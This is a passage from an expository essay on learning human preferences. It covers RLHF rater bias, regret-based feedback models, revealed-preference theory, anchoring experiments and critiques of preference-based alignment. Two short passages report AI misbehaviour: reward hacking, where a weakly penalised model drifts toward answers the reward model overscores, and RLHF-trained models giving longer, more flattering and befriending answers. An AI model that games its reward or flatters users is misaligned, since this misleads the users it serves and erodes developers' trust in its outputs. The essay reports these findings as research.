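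Some of the missing accuracy can't be recovered because people are inconsistent. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to both score and rank the four conversations, the top-scored conversation was also ranked first only 69 per cent of the time. But models can probably still improve. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge answers by a particular user's preferences, the best model stayed below 76 per cent in every domain, far short of a near-perfect benchmark.

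### Ratings that reflect a bias

Raters can also disagree because some are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that raters differ in expertise and attention as well as in values. A developer can give careless raters less weight by using a separate β for each rater, but a bias that most people share would still look like a preference.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set β separately for each rating. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects such a bias. The rating then gets

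$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and *k* sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer leads by log 3, or about 1.1. If the judge's estimates set β to 0.02 for the three and 0.98 for the fourth, the correct answer leads by about 3.5. It leads only because the fourth rater chose it, since a low β weakens a rating but doesn't reverse it.

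Horter and colleagues tested this on questions covering 29 biases, with simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the adjusted β answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before training. With a fixed β, accuracy fell to about 1.7 per cent, because a model trained to maximise reward gives the higher-scoring answer nearly every time rather than in proportion to the ratings.

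The result depends on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the adjustment raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge tended to call the wrong answer biased, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. Those labels supply the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't provide. They are easy to write for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but not for a question about how blunt a friend should be.

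### What raters think they are judging

A reward model can also misread careful raters if it assumes they are judging something else. Researchers who train robots often show raters two short clips of behaviour. The usual partial-return model assumes that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the softmax to the totals. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that raters judge regret instead, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, write this by replacing each reward with the advantage

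$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

which is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

Suppose the woman who likes the roof garden rates two clips of a robot that acts for her. In one it waits in the lobby, for a reward of 0, and in the other it takes the lift, for a reward of −0.1. If she judges by partial return with a β of 1, she prefers the waiting clip 52 per cent of the time. If she judges by regret, she prefers the lift clip 71 per cent of the time, because waiting falls 0.89 short of the best action.

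If a rater judges by regret but the analyst assumes she judges by partial return, the analyst will conclude that pressing the lift button is itself worth 0.89 more than waiting. A robot trained on that reward does well while the lift works but keeps pressing the button when the lift breaks. Knox and colleagues describe this error in the title of a 2024 paper as learning advantage "and mistaking it for reward".

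The two models agree when a rater compares single answers to a question, because nothing follows the answer and the value of the best possible answer cancels out of the comparison. They can differ when a rater judges one step of a long task, such as an AI system's change to a program it is still writing.

Regret also depends on what the rater expects to happen next. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's choice depends partly on how well she thinks the car can drive. Dandekar and colleagues propose measuring advantage against the policy the rater expects the system to follow, instead of the best possible policy.

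To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video, and the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can change ratings, but weak evidence of how much.

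A system can score worse when its rater either overestimates or underestimates how reliably it carries out its chosen moves. In a simulated grid with cliffs, a system that always carried out its chosen moves scored 7.9 when the simulated rater knew this and 3.5 when the rater thought it moved at random half the time. A system that did move at random half the time scored −7.4 when the rater knew this and −8.5 when the rater assumed it never did. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour before they start rating.

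### Does training need the true reward?

Developers can reply that they need a reward that produces good answers, whether or not it is anyone's true reward. Rawat similarly holds that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the ratings only partially identify the reward.

The reply fully solves the problem of the missing levels, because adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change which answer is best. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this. The unknown constant for each question cancels out when two answers are compared.

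It deals less well with pooling. If π₀ is the model before the final stage and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and A has the pooled lead of 0.41. With a λ of 1, it gives A 60 per cent of the time, the same as the raters' share. With a λ of 0.1, it gives A 98 per cent of the time, and the four raters who strongly prefer B almost never get it. A weak penalty also lets the model drift towards unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem developers call reward hacking.

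The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is good evidence that ratings can be useful even when they don't fully describe what people want. Two years after giving the PRISM ratings, participants preferred both models trained on them to the generic one. The advantage also held in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the original study had not assigned.

But the trained models' answers were also longer, with more flattery and more attempts to befriend users. Participants rated flattering and friendly conversations higher, and this held after the researchers accounted for length. Length explained much of the pooled model's lead over the generic one, though the personal model kept a significant lead.

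The defence is therefore strongest when raters largely agree and can see at once what makes an answer good, as with a clear summary of a short text. It is weaker for advice, because someone who asks whether to leave her job may prefer the answer that praises her plan, and she rates the answers months before she can know whether the plan was good.

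## Which choices count as evidence of what a person wants?

If the office worker orders from the café the evening before but buys a doughnut at the shop door, an analyst has to decide which choice to treat as the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe how some people trust the earlier choice in such cases because the person makes it away from temptation, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

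### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel begin with a rule that never overrules a choice. They describe each decision by the set of options *X* and the circumstances *d*, such as the time of day, which may affect her choice but which someone choosing on her behalf would ignore. One option ranks above another only if she never picks the second when the first is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y\;\iff\;y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every }(X,d)\text{ with }x,y\in X$$

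Here *C(X,d)* is the set of options she is willing to choose. The rule doesn't rank the café against the doughnut, because she has picked each when she could have had the other. But if she never buys a supermarket sandwich when either is available, both rank above the sandwich.

This ranking is never circular, provided the analyst knows what she would choose from every finite set of options. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. If someone offered her all three, she would have to pick one, but under the rule she never picks an option when a higher-ranked one is available.

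Such caution leaves many pairs unranked. An analyst can rank more of them by removing some choices from the evidence, which narrows what Bernheim and Rangel call the welfare-relevant domain. They propose removing choices in which the person misperceived her options, for instance because her attention or memory failed. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left when the traffic is coming from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that they want to be hit, so the analyst relies on what the same visitors do when they notice the traffic.

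Asking the office worker which of her two choices should count would not settle the question. Her answer would be another choice made away from the doughnut, and whether such choices should count is what is in dispute. Giving her answer special authority would require a further choice about which choices count, which would need another to support it, and so on without end.

### Mistakes need an assumption

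Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even a perfectly rational person's choices don't show what is good for her. Suppose someone always shares her money when she has the opportunity. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and wish nobody had asked. Watching whether she hides from a charity collector may not show which is true, since hiding could also make her feel guilty.

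Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) think that choices can reveal both preferences and mistakes if the analyst adds a few assumptions. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a fair coin that has just landed heads six times. A woman can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55 per cent chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails gives her a 45 per cent chance. She bets on tails. If she wants the dollar and doesn't care how the coin lands, she must think that tails has a probability above 55 per cent, which is false because the coin is fair.

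Her mistake then helps reveal her tastes. After six heads, she prefers to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the reverse. After six tails, her preference switches. Both times, she wants the blueberries to come with the outcome she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she must like them better.

The inference depends on assuming that she values a dollar equally after heads and after tails. Someone who enjoys betting that the next flip will differ from the last would place the same bets without any false belief. Kőszegi and Rabin reject that explanation as silly, and most people would agree, but their rejection relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

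A similar bet, with a small payment for correctly naming the lunch she will buy, would show whether the office worker foresees her own lapses. If she keeps naming the café and buying doughnuts, she is wrong about her future behaviour. She could make that mistake whichever lunch she really wants.

### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) used experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions to test three ways of detecting suspect choices. They call a person's choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of that person's goals and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently on their behalf. They look for misunderstandings and failures to find the best option, and don't judge the goals themselves. For example, someone who knows everything about sugary drinks and still thinks the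 pleasure outweighs the harm has made no error that facts could reveal.

The experiments concern two familiar patterns. Small-stakes risk aversion is a reluctance to gamble even when only a few dollars are at stake. In the common ratio effect, people become more willing to take the riskier option when both options' chances of winning shrink by the same factor.

In one version of the task, participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of 30 dollars. The sure sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payoff in half the choices and a dollar less in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. In the other version, both chances were a fifth as large. For example, a choice between a sure 23 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 30 became a choice between a 20 per cent chance of 23 and a 16 per cent chance of 30. Expected utility theory predicts the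 same preference in both versions, because multiplying both expected utilities by 0.2 doesn't change which is larger. In the main experiment, participants took the sure sum 74 per cent of the time in the first version and its counterpart 15 percentage points less often in the second.

The first test checks for misunderstanding. Participants filled in a table with the chances and payments for each option, and an error in the table made their choice suspect. The second test measures their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The third test, like Oprea's mirrors, checks whether the same pattern appears in riskless copies of the tasks. In these copies, a gamble on 30 dollars became a guaranteed payment that participants had to calculate from a formula, so choosing the smaller amount was clearly a mistake.

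| Choices | Took the safe option | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Risky tasks | 76% | 17 points |
| Riskless copies | 64% | 14 points |

According to the first test, neither caution nor the common ratio effect comes from misunderstanding, since both are stronger among choices that people understood. The confidence test suggests that the people who took risks were mistaken, whereas the riskless copies suggest that both patterns are errors.

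The table test is reliable within limits, but it misses many mistakes. In the riskless copies, participants who filled in the tables first still chose the smaller amount 11 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of those mistakes passed the test because they followed a correct table.

Bernheim and colleagues distrust the confidence test because low confidence is often just a sign that someone has chosen to gamble. They gave 600 new participants eight possible reasons for doubt, each with an example, and asked how well each one applied. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a poor decision, such as misunderstanding the options, were top-rated for only 22 per cent. A more precisely worded question about confidence raised that figure to 38 per cent.

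Some people mistakenly thought the riskless copies were risky. When a participant's table showed a risk that didn't exist, the participant chose the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, and the common ratio effect was 23 points. In the other cases, the figures were 53 per cent and 4 points. The researchers then ran an experiment closer to Oprea's format and reminded half of its 1,200 participants that the copies involved no risk. In the first block of tasks, this group still chose the smaller amount 27 per cent of the time, but their errors hardly resembled risk aversion. They remained as cautious as the other participants in the real gambles.

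This is strong evidence that riskless copies can't prove that risk aversion is a mistake. The evidence against the confidence test is somewhat weaker because it relies on people's accounts of their own doubts. Neither result proves that the caution is a considered preference. An adviser to the woman who takes the sure 40 dollars would have no good reason to overrule her, but still wouldn't know that she had chosen well.

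### Preferences that people build while answering

Analysts who look for mistakes in a person's choices assume that the person wanted something before anyone asked. Paul Slovic and other psychologists argue that people often construct a preference while answering. If they are right, the question helps create what the analyst is trying to measure, so the choice isn't a noisy measurement of a hidden parameter.

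The best-known evidence comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy something. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of 56 dollars for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered 16. For an ordinary bottle of wine, the averages were about 28 and 9 dollars.

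The students may not have known what the products were worth, so Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second noise so that they knew what they were pricing. Some considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths, the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60.

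Yet each person's answers were orderly, and people gave higher prices for better products and longer noises. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone who would pay anything from 5 to 30 dollars for a wine may agree to 25 for no particular reason, remember that answer, and keep later answers consistent with it.

This account is a problem for every method of fitting parameters to choices. A person who remembers her arbitrary first answer can satisfy GARP, and a model fitted to some of her choices can predict the held-out ones from the same session. Parameter recovery tests wouldn't reveal this either, because the simulated people have fixed parameters by design. Even unlimited data would only give a more precise estimate of the valuation that the first question happened to produce.

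### How much was there before the question?

In the same experiment, though, over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they had rankings even though they lacked settled prices. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can use this partial order by treating the anchor as a circumstance of the choice. If a woman would pay up to 9 dollars for a bottle after seeing a low number and up to 28 after a high one, she is better off buying it at 5 dollars and not buying it at 40. Her choices are an unclear guide only at prices between 9 and 28 dollars.

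Anchors also have less influence than the early results suggested. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the stated price. For openly random anchors the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in prices. In the original experiment with products, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The lottery result matters most for estimates of risk sensitivity.

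Choices between lotteries show some consistency too. Bernheim and colleagues found 1,614 cases in which a participant chose between a gamble and a safe payment, and also between the same gamble and a lower safe payment. Participants took the gamble over the higher payment but refused it for the lower one in only 6 per cent of these cases. Someone choosing at random would do so 25 per cent of the time.

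But a question can also shape an answer without an anchor. The five risk tasks that Crosetto compared gave very different exponents without using any random number. The view that preferences are constructed is therefore convincing for an exact price or exponent, but much less so for strong preferences. For example, the stability that Frey and colleagues found in self-ratings of risk-taking over six months would be unlikely if people invented their attitudes afresh each time.

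### Should an AI system pursue preferences at all?

If people construct some of their preferences, a machine that tries to satisfy those preferences as fully as possible may be pursuing the wrong goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the target of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. It disputes the assumptions that people roughly maximise a utility function, that any rational agent should, and that an aligned system is one that satisfies a person's preferences or everyone's preferences combined in some way.

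Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people form preferences from values and reasons, which a utility function leaves out. A woman deciding whether to take a better-paid job far from her elderly parents may have no rate at which she would trade money for time with them, but a model with a single utility scale will still assign her one. They suggest models that can leave such options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. They also point out that expected utility theory includes no standard for which preferences are acceptable, and that it is unclear what satisfying someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict.

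The proposed alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people it affects negotiate those standards. This has a clear advantage in the case of the customer choosing a loan, because "Tell her the total cost before she signs" is a sensible standard whether or not she would still prefer the lower monthly payment.

The proposal still requires inferring preferences. A good assistant has to find out what this customer wants once she knows the cost. The people who negotiate the standards must also express their views, and the wording of the questions may influence those views too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, so their objection applies mainly to general assistants.

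### Wishes, second thoughts and reasons

An assistant that asks people what they want, instead of relying on their choices, assumes that they can predict their own wants. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which people with a heroin addiction put a price on the same future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had no craving at the time offered significantly less than those who did. The office worker, if asked after dinner, could similarly misjudge how much she will want a doughnut at noon.

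Researchers can also show people a conflict in their choices and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to say which principles of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a principle they had endorsed, many participants revised the choices to fit it. This is good evidence that they saw the violations as mistakes. But treating the revised choice as the better one assumes that reflection improved their judgement, and that they weren't just trying to look consistent to the experimenter.

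People can also explain their choices, as Bernheim and colleagues' participants did when they gave reasons for their doubts. An explanation can distinguish choices that look identical, such as giving from generosity and giving from guilt, but only if people know their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know them and give plausible reasons instead.

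These kinds of evidence go wrong for different reasons, so they are more convincing when they agree. If the office worker orders from the café in advance, regrets the doughnut afterwards and explains that she is trying to eat better, an assistant has good reason to place the order early. If she enjoys every doughnut and never mentions the café again, the assistant should ask her at noon what she wants.
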